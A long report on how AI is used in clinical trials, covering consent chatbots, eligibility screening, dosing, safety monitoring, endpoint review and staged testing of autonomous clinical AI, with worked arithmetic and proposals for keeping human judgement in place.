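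Because the families chose for themselves, the chatbot may have attracted people who were already keen to join or comfortable online. Much of the 11-day difference may also have come from the difficulty of finding a time when staff and families were both free. Over a third of chatbot users finished outside 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays.

The chatbot also used a fixed script that the ethics committee had approved, with ready-made replies for users to choose from. It could not generate a reassuring answer of its own, so the study is weak evidence about chatbots that generate their own answers.

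A ten-question quiz replaced a staff member's judgement that the person was properly informed. Of the 59 people who took it, 57 passed within two attempts, and staff contacted the other two. For the 57 who passed, the quiz was a substitute for human judgement, even though the software was simple. Seven people at first gave the wrong answer about whether they would benefit from the study, more than for any other question. The chatbot explained the right answer before asking again, so some people may have passed by remembering it. Families who talked to staff did not take the quiz, so the study can't show which group understood more.

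Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, built a newer system that uses a language model. It uses a study's approved documents to answer questions and filters out those outside its scope. It should also decline some questions about the study itself, such as whether a person ought to take part. In tests, it refused 97 of 100 questions it should not answer, but answered only about 25 of 36 legitimate ones. GPT-4, given the consent document, answered all 36 but refused only 90 of the 100.

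For a risky trial, the RESPECT results are probably preferable, because a participant can take an unanswered question to staff but may never find out that an answer was inappropriate. Five members of the research team rated the system's answers, mostly favourably, but no participants tested it. Giorgi and colleagues intend it to supplement the consent process, not replace it.

The closest randomised evidence concerns consent to treatment. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews several small trials. In one, patients who used AI understood the risks of a procedure better than those informed by a physician. In another, AI shortened consultations before a vasectomy from 10.6 to 7.7 minutes. These results may not carry over to research, where participants also have to understand that chance may decide their treatment and that the trial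 may not help them.

A more engaging format does not always improve understanding. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a randomised trial, without AI, that added videos to an electronic consent form. About 87% of people who were given only the text understood it well, compared with 84% to 87% of those who were also given a video.

### Which parts of consent need a person?

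A chatbot can reasonably describe the visits, repeat the risks and check whether a patient remembers them, but a quiz cannot show whether she is choosing freely. A woman who joins because her son insists could answer every question correctly, while a nurse might notice that she looks at him before each answer. The request to take part should also come from a person, because participants are owed a justification from someone they can hold accountable for it. In the heart-failure trial, a patient could use a chatbot at home and then meet the investigator, who would ask what worries her before she signs.

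Some participants need more time with a human. WHO thinks chatbots may be unsuitable for children and vulnerable people, who require more careful and empathetic attention. Savage and colleagues had staff seek the agreement of children aged 7 to 17. The same caution makes sense for people with dementia, people who have just received a frightening diagnosis, and anyone considering a high-risk trial. WHO thinks a chatbot may be useful for low-risk research that already uses electronic consent.

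But human contact can also put pressure on people, and some patients agree to take part because they don't want to disappoint their doctor. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao and Karahalios, 2023) compared a chatbot with a form for consent to online research, and found that the chatbot improved people's reading of the consent form, gave them a greater sense of agency and reduced the power gap between them and the researcher. A shy patient might ask a chatbot a question she would be embarrassed to ask a cardiologist. It therefore makes sense to offer both a chatbot and a person, as long as patients can reach the person without having to explain why.

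### Asking for human review or declining AI

Participants may want a person to reconsider an AI decision, or may not want AI involved at all. For administrative AI, the MRCT Center asks whether people can review or override the AI's decisions, but not whether participants can request this. India's guidelines let patients refuse AI.

The advantage of review on request over routine review is that the person asking often has information the AI lacks. If the woman says that the screener must have misread an old note about her kidneys, the reviewer knows where to look. The reviewer should start from her notes rather than the AI's answer. Such requests can't replace checks on the patients the screener rejects, because few of those patients will know to ask.

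Whether a participant can decline the AI and stay in the trial depends on what the trial uses it for. A nurse can read her notes instead of an AI screener, and a typist can transcribe her interview. These alternatives cost more than software but don't affect the comparison between the drug and the placebo, so it would be hard to justify making her leave.

Letting participants decline the use of AI is more of a problem when AI measures the trial's results. Suppose software measures most participants' heart scans and a cardiologist measures the scans of those who decline. If more people decline in one group than in the other, a difference between the two methods could look like an effect of the drug. The sponsor can probably allow a few refusals, especially if it has checked that the two methods agree.

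If a trial is testing the AI itself, a participant who declines the AI usually has to leave the trial. A participant in TRANSFORM can't choose the usual-care group to avoid AI-guided treatment, because letting people choose their group would make the comparison unfair. Researchers should tell her this before she joins, and her ordinary care should not suffer if she says no. She can still ask a physician to reconsider a particular recommendation. If she faints after a dose increase, her safety comes before the comparison, and the researchers can record the change to her treatment and analyse her results in her original group.

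Screening raises a different problem because the software may read a patient's notes before anyone has asked her about the trial. A hospital could tell all its patients about such searches and let them opt out, but a poster in a corridor would probably not be enough. WHO cites conditions for opting out of research with online data that would suit this case too: people must know they can opt out, have enough information, know they can withdraw their data, and have a genuine chance to object.

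### Diagnoses that nobody asked for

A search of medical records can also produce a diagnosis that the patient never asked for. WHO gives the examples of software that identifies people who have tuberculosis without knowing it, or people at high risk of HIV who might benefit from preventive drugs. Such findings can lead to valuable treatment. They also create sensitive new information about people who never agreed to the search, and could expose them to distress, stigma or discrimination. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, gives people a right to know information collected about their health, but requires others to respect a wish not to know.

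The inference may also be wrong. Suppose software searches 10,000 records for a condition that 100 of the patients have without knowing it. If it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it will flag 585 people, and only 90 of them (about 15%) will have the condition. A letter inviting all 585 to a trial "for people with your condition" would give 495 of them a false diagnosis.

WHO suggests that researchers may need to plan how they will inform people, protect their right to refuse the trial and anything that follows, and arrange suitable treatment for those identified. The patient's own doctor could check the record first and then offer to discuss a possible health finding, without naming it in a letter. The offer may worry the patient, but she can still decline to hear more.

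How far to respect a wish not to know depends partly on the condition. The case for telling someone is strong with tuberculosis, which is treatable and could infect the person's family. It is much weaker with an uncertain prediction of a dementia that nobody can prevent. Researchers should settle this before they run the software, and ask patients in general terms which kinds of finding they would want to hear about. If staff ask only the people the software has flagged, the question will reveal that there is a finding.

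## How is human judgement kept while the trial runs?

Once the heart-failure trial is running, staff make the same kinds of decision hundreds of times, often in a hurry, and can easily start signing off without careful review. To prevent this, a site needs a named person for each decision and routine checks that would show if that person had stopped exercising judgement.

Under good clinical practice, sites already keep a log of delegated tasks and who performs them. As Wójcik and colleagues point out, sites delegate these tasks to people. An AI system is a tool those people use, so the log lists the nurse who runs an AI screener rather than the screener itself.

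| Task | What AI can do | What a person still decides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility screening | Read records and flag possible participants | Whether this patient meets the entry conditions | Investigator |
| Dosing | Predict drug levels and suggest doses | Whether to change this participant's dose | Investigator |
| Adverse events | Search notes and sensor readings for signs of harm | Whether the drug caused the harm, and whether she should stop taking it | Investigator |
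| Endpoint assessment | Classify possible outcomes, such as hospital stays for heart failure | Whether an event counts in the results | Committee of doctors |
| Data cleaning | Find odd or missing values and draft queries | What really happened, and whether to correct the record | Investigator |

### Eligibility screening

RECTIFIER, the screener that did slightly better than study staff on old records, has since gone through a randomised trial, which Unlu and colleagues published in *JAMA* in February 2025. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a heart-failure trial called COPILOT-HF. In the AI group, RECTIFIER screened the records, and staff then quickly reviewed the charts of patients it had marked as eligible.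 The people who telephoned patients did not know which method had found them.

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that AI-assisted screening identified 458 eligible patients (20.4% of its group) and manual screening identified 284 (12.7%). The subdistribution hazard ratio was 1.78, which means roughly that AI-assisted screening identified eligible patients at 1.78 times the rate of manual screening. Of the patients screened, 35 from the AI group and 19 from the manual group enrolled.

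Both groups worked for a set period, so the first result partly measures how fast they got through the charts. Because few people enrolled, a simple calculation gives a wide range for the true enrolment ratio, from about 1.05 to 3.2. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the people who enrolled through each method, but with 54 people they could have detected only large ones. Three of the researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

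The trial shows that AI with a quick human check can fill a study faster. It is much weaker evidence that the staff exercised judgement, because Mass General Brigham does not report how many of RECTIFIER's mistakes the staff caught, or describe any review of the charts it rejected.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a 2026 randomised evaluation using hundreds of real patient records. Staff with AI were the most accurate, and AI alone was less accurate than staff alone. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh, one of the study's leaders, puts staff accuracy at 76% with AI and 71% without it.

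The benefit varied a lot between entry conditions. For tumour biomarkers, accuracy was 91% with AI and 81% without. But AI made staff less accurate on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life, which clinicians normally judge by meeting the patient. Staff who used the AI did worse where it was badly wrong. Where it was right but staff distrusted it, staff and AI together did worse than the AI alone. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore fix the first problem but make the second worse. Telling them which conditions the AI assesses accurately would probably help more.

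AI saved no time in this study. Staff spent about 37 minutes on each chart with or without it, and Parikh suggests that they spent less time searching for information and more time checking the AI's work. Guido and colleagues had found that AI saved much of the time but left accuracy unchanged, so a site can't count on AI to save time or to improve accuracy. A hospital that cuts screening hours because it has bought an AI tool may remove the time that made the combination of staff and AI accurate. The company Mendel.ai funded Parikh's study but had no role in its design or analysis.

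People also miss eligible patients. In 2026, *Translating evidence into practice* reported a test of TrialGPT, a language-model screener that researchers had adapted for a real trial. It correctly classified 144 of 149 patients. In a subset of 55 patients that staff also screened by hand, TrialGPT found 9 of the 11 eligible patients and the staff found 4. TrialGPT wrongly passed three ineligible patients and the staff wrongly passed one. Because the subset included only 11 eligible patients, TrialGPT's true sensitivity (the share of eligible patients it finds) could be from 52% to 95%.

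A screener's results in one trial are also a poor guide to its results in the next. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* found that the sensitivity of the older ChatGPT-4.0 ranged from 0% to 100% across several breast cancer protocols. Current models are far better, but a site should still retest its screener for every new set of entry conditions.

### What happens to 2,000 records

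An invented example shows what reviewers can and can't catch. Suppose a site runs its screener over 2,000 records, 200 of them from eligible patients. The screener correctly flags 95% of eligible patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 90% of ineligible patients (its specificity).

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 180 | 370 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,620 | 1,630 |
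| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Nearly half of the flags are wrong, because ineligible patients outnumber eligible ones nine to one. Reviewers who catch 90% of the wrong flags let 18 ineligible patients through, while those who catch 60% let 72 through, which would be more than a quarter of all the patients they pass.

Reviewers who check only the flagged records would not find the 10 eligible patients the screener missed, even if they made no mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues call such losses "largely invisible", whereas an inspector can find an ineligible participant in the records and will treat the enrolment as a major protocol breach.

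The site can look for the missed patients by auditing records that the screener didn't flag. A random 10% audit covers 163 records. It has a 90% chance of leaving out any given missed patient, so the chance that it leaves out all 10 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. That gives it about a 65% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, staff would need to read about 26% of the unflagged records, or around 420.

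The same audit is much better at detecting a poor screener than at finding individual missed patients. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pooled studies of AI that identifies eligibility criteria in patients' records and found an average sensitivity of 80%. At that sensitivity, the screener would miss 40 of the 200 eligible patients, and a 10% audit would find at least one of them about 98% of the time. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because nearly 30 missed patients could still be among the 1,630.

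Auditors can find more missed patients by checking records where the screener is likely to fail. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* reports that missing structured data caused 28% of the errors in one cancer matching system, often because a record implied but didn't state that the patient met a condition. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed patients are among 200 unusually sparse records. An audit of 163 of those records would almost certainly find several. That audit wouldn't show how often the screener fails overall, so a site needs some random checks too.

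European data protection law gives sites another reason to check, because it restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an automated score can count as the decision if the person acting on it relies on it heavily. Wójcik and colleagues note that no court has settled whether being left out of a trial is a significant enough effect. A site that can't show meaningful human review could still have to argue that it isn't.

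### Dosing

*From Design to Closure* (Vats and Alam, 2025) describes neural networks that model how the body handles a drug and how the drug acts on the body, to help predict the best dose. But even if a model predicts blood levels well, following its advice may not improve patients' outcomes. TRANSFORM, the coronary plaque trial, should provide randomised evidence on whether using AI to guide treatment intensity helps patients.

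The investigator should decide each participant's dose, for the same reasons that apply to any medical decision in a trial. In early-phase trials, someone must also decide whether to give the next group of participants a higher dose than the last. Suppose one of three people at the current dose has a serious reaction. From that result alone, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. AI might narrow the range by combining the result with laboratory data, but a person still has to decide how much uncertainty it is fair to ask the next volunteers to accept, and be able to explain that decision to them.

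The protocol can also limit the damage from a failed check. It might set a maximum dose and a maximum single increase, and prevent the software from suggesting anything beyond them. If the software gives no suggestion, the investigator should review the dose as usual and not assume that it can stay the same.

### Adverse events

An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. AI can search for such events between visits, in clinic notes, laboratory results and readings from wearable devices. It can also compare sites. If three hospitals each record one case of an unusual rash, no single investigator has much reason to worry, but software that reads all three reports might detect the pattern and alert the sponsor.

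Wójcik and colleagues scored the evidence for AI in safety surveillance 4 out of 8, because most studies tested it on stored data about medicines' side effects rather than during a trial. They think AI should only sort and prioritise possible problems for the investigator and a safety physician to review.

Even sorting alerts can replace judgement. Suppose the software ranks 60 alerts a day and the physician has time for 20. If it ranks a participant's chest discomfort 55th, nobody will consider it that day, and the ranking has in effect replaced the physician's decision about whether it can wait. A safer rule is that AI may move an alert up the list but may not move it down or close it. False alarms would still take up time, but the AI could not push down an alert that ordinary procedures would have brought to the physician. Staff should also keep asking participants at every visit how they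 have been, because a system that reads notes can't find a symptom that nobody wrote down.

The investigator then judges whether the drug caused the event. For the woman with a new rash, AI can help by listing her other medicines, the dates she started them and similar reports from other sites. He should record his own opinion of the cause before he sees the AI's assessment.

### Endpoint assessment

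An endpoint is an outcome, such as a hospital stay for heart failure, that researchers count to find out whether a treatment works. In DELIVER, the software agreed with the committee of doctors on 83% of 1,597 events. Agreement rose to 91% when people took over the least certain 16% of events.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the disagreements were, if we assume that the reviewers matched the committee on every event they took over. About 144 disagreements then remained among the roughly 1,340 events that the software was confident enough to decide alone, or 11%. There had been about 271 disagreements before the reviewers stepped in, so around 127 were among the 256 uncertain events, or half. The software's uncertainty was a good guide to where it needed help, but many of its disagreements with the committee were on events where it was confident.

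Committees make mistakes too, so not every disagreement with them is an error. Aggarwal and Bhatt note that researchers debate how much these committees add. The estimated effect of the drug barely changed in DELIVER, but it might change more in another trial.

Working alone, the software had a sensitivity of 88%, so it missed about 12% of the events that the committee counted. If there were 100 true events in the placebo group and 76 in the drug group, the drug-to-placebo ratio would be 0.76. If the software missed 12% in both groups, it would count 88 and 67, and the ratio would still be 0.76. But if the drug changed patients' symptoms, doctors might describe their hospital stays differently, and the software might miss 20% in the drug group. It would then count 88 and 61, a ratio of 0.69, and the drug would look better than it is.

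A sponsor should therefore have people classify a random sample of the events that the software was confident about, and compare the software's errors between the treatment groups. An independent statistician can make the comparison without telling anyone else who received the drug. The committee should remain responsible for defining an event and for deciding how uncertain the software must be before an event goes to a person.

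AI could also reveal who is receiving the drug. Doctors who classify endpoints normally aren't told, so that their hopes for the drug can't influence their decisions. Aggarwal and Bhatt warn that AI with access to large amounts of data might infer this, for instance from a typical side effect. The simplest protection is to give the software only the documents those doctors would see.

### Data cleaning

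Before researchers analyse a trial's data, staff look for values that are missing, impossible or inconsistent, and ask the site about them. AI can find such values and draft the queries. This may reduce work at the sites and let the sponsor finalise the data sooner, but Wójcik and colleagues scored the evidence at only 3 out of 8.

Correcting what looks like a typing error can hide a safety problem. Suppose a participant's potassium is recorded as 7.1, when her earlier results were all close to 4. Software might reasonably suggest that someone mistyped 4.1, but if the 7.1 is real, she is in danger. So AI may flag a value but should not overwrite it, and the investigator should check the laboratory report before anyone changes the record. The system needs to keep the old value, the new value, the name of the person who made the change and the reason for it.

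Machine learning can also fill in missing values, as Vats and Alam describe. These values are estimates rather than observations, so the trial's statisticians should decide how to use them before they see the results.

### Controls for everyday work

A site can combine several controls, and most of them are cheap compared with running a trial.

Investigators can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This is practical for decisions about doses and the causes of adverse events. Doing it for all 2,000 records would remove the reason for having a screener, but a reviewer could do it for a random tenth of the flagged records. The site would then know how often the AI changes the reviewer's mind.

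Reviewers should give a reason whether they accept or override the AI's answer. If only overriding requires a reason, a tired reviewer will accept the answer. A useful reason cites something in the patient's record, such as a heart scan, rather than the AI's summary of the record. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Unlock EHR Data to Determine Trial Eligibility* describes a screening tool that gives justifications coordinators can check, and one of its researchers considers this the difference between a usable tool and an unusable one.

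A trial team can use the log of decisions to detect nominal review even when nobody knows which flags are correct. In the example of 2,000 records, a reviewer who catches 90% of the 180 wrong flags will reject 162 of the 370 flagged patients, or 44%. One who catches 60% will reject 108, or 29%. If a reviewer rejects only 4%, either the screener has become far more accurate or the reviewer has stopped checking.

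Seeded errors help test an investigator's judgement when real errors are rare. If a dose recommender is wrong in 2% of cases, an investigator might go weeks without seeing a mistake, and his log would show almost no overrides even if he was careful. The site can insert invented cases with wrong recommendations and count how many he catches. If he catches 12 of 20, his true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%, but it is very unlikely to be 90%. The invented cases must never reach the pharmacy or the trial's data, and staff should know that the site uses them, but not which cases they are.

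A workload limit makes the other controls realistic. At the cancer study's 37 minutes per chart, reviewing 370 flagged records would take about 228 hours, and auditing 163 unflagged ones would take another 100. If a nurse has ten hours a week for this, the software should release about 16 records a week and queue the rest. Wójcik and colleagues note that most trial agreements have no budget line for checking AI, and warn that nobody is likely to do it unless someone pays for it and a named person is responsible.

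Version control means that the site knows which software produced each answer and that nobody changes the software without notice. Staff can keep 100 old records as a fixed test and run them again after every update. If nine answers change, someone should look at those nine records before the new version screens any patients. Language models may not give the same answer twice, so they need repeated runs. Sites often have little power over updates, since the sponsor or vendor may control them. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm advises sponsors to treat this as a regulatory matter as well as a purchasing one.

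Drift is a change in an AI system's performance over time, for example because the clinic starts to write its notes differently. The site should set a threshold for drift before the trial starts. If careful reviewers usually find about 49 of every 100 flags wrong, the count in most batches of 100 will fall between 39 and 59 through chance variation alone, so a count outside that range should prompt an investigation. A count of 30 could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers are letting wrong flags through.

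Stopping rules define when staff must switch off the AI, who decides, and what happens to the patients it has already assessed. Suppose staff must suspend the screener if a 10% audit of unflagged records finds three or more eligible patients. If the screener has missed 10 patients, as expected, the audit would still lead to a suspension about 7% of the time. If it has missed 40, the audit would lead to a suspension about 78% of the time. Lowering the limit to two would catch more bad screeners, but it would also suspend one that is performing as expected about a quarter of the time. Wójcik and colleagues want sites to set the conditions for using a tool and for withdrawing it at the same time, and to run any pilot alongside the existing process so that the AI can be wrong without harming the trial.

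These controls don't cover software the site doesn't know about. Wójcik and colleagues give the example of a coordinator who pastes a long medical document into a public chatbot and gets a plausible summary that omits a reason for excluding the patient. The sponsor later notices the mistake, but nobody can establish which model the coordinator used or what she entered. Wójcik and colleagues suspect this may be the most common way AI use goes wrong in trials. A ban may not be enough, so they suggest that hospitals also offer an approved tool for the same tasks.

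The controls have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Control | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | Tested with tissue samples. It made the AI's influence visible but did not prevent automation bias. |
| Reasons for accepting and overriding | Wójcik and colleagues propose decision logs but have not tested them. |
| Audits of unflagged cases | The chance of finding missed patients follows from arithmetic. The benefit depends on what staff do with the results. |
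| Seeded errors | Experiments have used planted errors to measure automation bias. That does not show that seeding keeps reviewers alert for months. |
| Workload limits | The tissue experiment included time pressure, but the numbers were too small for a proper test. |
| Version control, drift thresholds and stopping rules | Proposals from Wójcik and colleagues, based partly on existing rules for computerised systems. |

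Referring uncertain cases to a person has better direct support, which comes from DELIVER, although that study used records from a completed trial. Villa, Eadie and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials*, call for rigorous prospective validation, meaning tests of AI in trials as they happen. Sites could contribute with little extra work by randomly assigning some reviewers to seeded errors or shorter lists and comparing what they catch with what other reviewers catch.

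### AI agents that chain tasks together

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, often using other software, without a person directing each step. An agent in the heart-failure trial might read a patient's notes, decide that she is eligible, book her first visit, and fill in the form that records her health at the start of the trial.

Small errors add up along such a chain. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it will get all five right in about 90% of cases. Related errors can be harder to notice. If the agent mistakes lung disease for heart failure when it reads the notes, it may copy the mistake into the starting form. The form will then match the agent's summary, so the investigator has to check the original notes and scan to find the mistake.

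*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system of this kind for early cancer trials. It classifies patients as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous. If information is missing or unclear, it emails the investigator, a language model interprets the reply, and the system classifies the patient again. So far the researchers have tested it on invented cases.

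This uses an investigator's time efficiently, since he can supply a fact that only he knows. But the system sends him queries only about cases it flags as unclear, so he is never asked about a patient it misclassifies without flagging. It could also misinterpret his reply, so it should show him the new classification and let him confirm it.

Vendors of such systems also say that clinicians should keep the final decision. In Targeted Oncology's *Human Oversight in the Era of AI-Enabled Trial Matching* (2026), Shaalan Beg of ConcertAI describes agents that assemble records and rank candidates while clinicians decide on eligibility and consent. A site can enforce this through the agent's permissions. If the agent can draft an invitation but not send it, a person has to act before the patient hears from the trial. The site can restrict changing a dose, closing a safety alert or altering data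 in the same way. Wójcik and colleagues advise against letting AI act autonomously on eligibility, safety reports or endpoints.

The US government is funding a more ambitious version. On 30 September 2026 its health research agency, ARPA-H, launched SURPASS, a programme to make trials faster and smaller. One part, an "agentic operations layer", will automate trial start-up and speed up data collection and cleaning, according to BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials*. Another will analyse results continuously so that researchers can adapt a trial while it runs. Summaries of proposals were due on 30 November, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026), so the programme has no results yet.

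Software that adapts a trial can influence who takes part in it. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a simulation by Oikonomou and colleagues that used data from two completed trials. An algorithm predicted who would benefit most from treatment and made those people more likely to enrol. The simulated trials needed 14% to 18% fewer participants. In a real trial, people would have to decide in advance how far the algorithm could change enrolment, and the sponsor would have to accept that the results might apply to fewer patients.

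### The FDA's early-phase pilot

The FDA is considering how to use AI in early-phase trials, where researchers know least about a drug's dangers. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), published on 29 April, asked for comments on a pilot in which sponsors would use AI for tasks such as choosing doses, monitoring safety and deciding whether to continue developing a drug. The day before, the FDA had announced two trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, from which it would receive safety signals and results in real time.

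The request covers many of the controls that a site needs. It includes questions about how to detect drift, how to measure the time taken to find and respond to a safety signal, how to compare performance across sites and groups of patients, and how to assess "concordance between AI-supported and traditional decision-making". High concordance could mean that the AI is good or that people have stopped disagreeing with it, so the measure would be much more informative if people recorded their decisions before seeing the AI's. None of the questions is directly about which decisions a person must make, although one is about what role investigators and patient groups should play in governing AI.

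The FDA extended the comment period in May and received almost 240 responses, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked how the agency would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides by itself. It also asked whether an AI recommendation about dosing or safety would require a change to the protocol, and whether sponsors should disclose the AI in consent forms. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, asked the FDA to have people review the output of its own AI before it influences a regulatory decision. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought the proposed three to six months was rather short for a pilot, and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed.

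The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and choose the participants in August. But *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's 3 November review of federal trial initiatives, lists only the request for comments and the two real-time trials under this initiative, and names no chosen participants. The request has therefore not yet led to any published rule about who decides. For now, a sponsor that wants AI to help set doses in an early trial has to rely on the FDA's draft credibility framework and on good clinical practice.

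## Can a trial test AI that is meant to act alone?

Some developers are building AI to read a scan, renew a prescription or change a dose without a person checking first. A trial is the obvious way to find out whether that is safe, but the AI would have to make the decision for some participants, which is substitution. If the principle of support, not substitution, applies to every decision in research, it rules out such a trial. Hospitals would then have to refuse this kind of AI indefinitely or adopt it untested.

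WHO says that AI tools intended for direct use on people should be tested for safety and efficacy, and that this will require research with human participants. The MRCT Center's framework is harder to apply. Its first question about oversight is whether the AI will run "autonomously or unsupervised", which suggests that a committee might accept AI that does. But under the framework, investigators should also review outputs before these influence anyone's care, which is impossible in a group treated by AI alone.

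### Three possible answers

Banning these trials is the simplest answer and would protect people who might have joined one, but the AI could still reach patients through ordinary care. Utah, for example, let a company's system begin renewing real prescriptions under a state pilot.

Another answer is to permit the trials only if a person approves each output, so that every participant has a clinician who can catch mistakes. But such a trial tests the AI and the clinician together, so a hospital that later removed the clinician would be using the AI in a way that nobody had tested.

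The third answer is to apply the principle to responsibility for the trial rather than to every decision within it. The AI acts alone within limits set by people, who decide whether to run the trial, which patients may join, what the AI may do and when a physician must step in. Each participant decides whether to accept treatment on those terms.

This reading could become a loophole, because a sponsor could leave any software unsupervised and say that people were still responsible for the trial as a whole. But AI that a trial is testing differs from AI that merely helps to run one. In a trial of an autonomous dose recommender, participants have agreed to let software set their dose, a comparison group can reveal harm, and an ethics committee has approved the limits. None of this is true of enrolment software that rejects patients for a drug trial without human review. The third reading is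 defensible if it covers only the AI under test, and only questions of fact, since no trial result could settle what risk a participant should accept.

### Four stages of testing

Even then, researchers shouldn't start with AI acting alone. They can give it more freedom in stages, each of which answers a question that the previous one left open. For the heart-failure trial's dose recommender, the stages might look like this:

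| Stage | What the AI does | What researchers can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Suggests doses for old cases | Its error rate on those records, including for different groups of patients | How it copes with late or missing results in a working clinic |
| Silent mode | Suggests doses for current participants, but nobody treating them sees the suggestions | Its error rate on live data, and how often it gives no answer | How staff would react, and what its doses would do to people |
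| Supervised use | Makes a suggestion, and the investigator decides | How well the two perform together | How well the AI would perform without him |
| Limited autonomy | Changes doses within set limits, with a rescue plan | What happens to participants when nobody checks first | Whether it causes rare harms, or is safe outside those limits |

Testing AI on old records can make it look more useful than it is. WHO notes that a retrospective study may make one prediction per patient, whereas during treatment the AI has to predict repeatedly as new data arrive. In some retrospective studies, machine learning has done little better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

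Silent mode deals with the problem of live data only if the output stays hidden. In WHO's example of the tool for identifying bacteria and fungi, researchers wanted to validate the tool in clinical settings while keeping it out of clinical decisions. The ethics committee was concerned about whether the output would stay hidden, and asked what safety standards and checks should apply before any later clinical use. WHO thinks the committee could also have asked whether the tool would work for all patients and how clinicians would confirm its diagnoses.

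WHO does not report what the researchers answered. One good answer would be to store the software's results where laboratory staff can't open them until they have issued their own report. The protocol should also cover what to do if the tool appears to find a dangerous infection that the laboratory missed. A patient could die if nobody is told, but acting on an untested tool could expose her to a toxic drug she doesn't need. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the clinical team to compare the two sets of results each day and ask the laboratory to re-examine certain slides, without saying what the AI found.

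Researchers can also have clinicians judge the AI's advice before any patient receives it. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a blinded review in which ten clinicians each assessed 80 past consultations. For each one, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from either one of two AI models or the treating clinician. Without knowing the source, they marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. Blinding keeps reviewers from deferring to the AI or being prejudiced against it. But this kind of review measures only what clinicians think of the advice, and they may make the same mistakes as the AI.

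The last stage needs a rescue plan, which sets out how people will notice harm and reverse it in time. The dose recommender might be allowed to change a dose by only one step, and only for participants with healthy kidneys. A nurse could phone the next day, a laboratory could repeat the blood test within three days, and a physician on call could undo the change at any hour. The team would also need stopping rules. Such a plan works for a dose that causes dizziness within days, but it works badly for a missed cancer, which may cause no symptoms for two years. An AI that reads cancer scans on its own therefore needs much stronger evidence from the earlier stages.

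Sullivan (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* that autonomy is a property of the system in use, not a fixed property of the model. A person may still take the photograph, tell the patient the result or arrange the referral. The protocol should therefore name who does each task and who can override or suspend the AI.

### What a supervised trial does not measure

If the dose recommender gets 20 of every 1,000 suggestions wrong and investigators catch 10 of them, 10 wrong doses reach participants. A hospital that read only the trial's main result might expect 10 wrong doses per 1,000 from the software alone and get 20. Investigators can also make the AI look worse than it is by overruling many correct suggestions.

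Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording every suggestion before the investigator changes it. But for treatment that continues over weeks, even a perfect log isn't enough, because a supervised AI never has to respond to the full consequences of its own decisions. If the AI raises a participant's dose too far on Monday and the investigator corrects it, Thursday's blood test reflects the investigator's dose. Nobody finds out whether the AI would have recognised the harm and lowered the dose, or would have raised it again.

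Diagnosis from scans is different because reading a scan doesn't change it. Researchers can have people and AI read the same images separately and compare both readings with the patient's true condition. They can learn a lot this way about how accurately AI diagnoses alone, without leaving any patient's diagnosis to it, but not about what patients and staff would do if no clinician were involved.

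### When is it fair to let chance decide?

Randomly assigning patients to AI or a clinician is hard to justify if doctors already know which is better. Trials usually require clinical equipoise, which WHO describes as sufficient dispute or uncertainty about whether the new intervention is better than the standard one or a placebo. An individual investigator may have a hunch, as long as informed experts could reasonably disagree.

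Good results on old records do not by themselves show that AI is better than current care, so equipoise often remains. But poor results can rule out equipoise, because if the dose recommender did clearly worse than physicians in silent mode, nobody could fairly assign participants to it.

Equipoise also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. An AI that reads eye photographs slightly less accurately than a specialist might still help people who would never see one, so a trial among them could be fair. The same trial could be unfair in a city where everyone sees a specialist within a week, because the AI might offer patients there only a worse reading.

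The danger in that argument is that it treats inadequate care as a reason to test weaker tools on poor people. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report this concern from a panel of 14 American experts who discussed autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Several feared that cheap AI could entrench a lower tier of care. Most thought equipoise was much the same for AI as for other medical interventions. Some thought the uncertainty it requires should concern what happens after screening, such as follow-up care, while two thought researchers could consider screening by itself.

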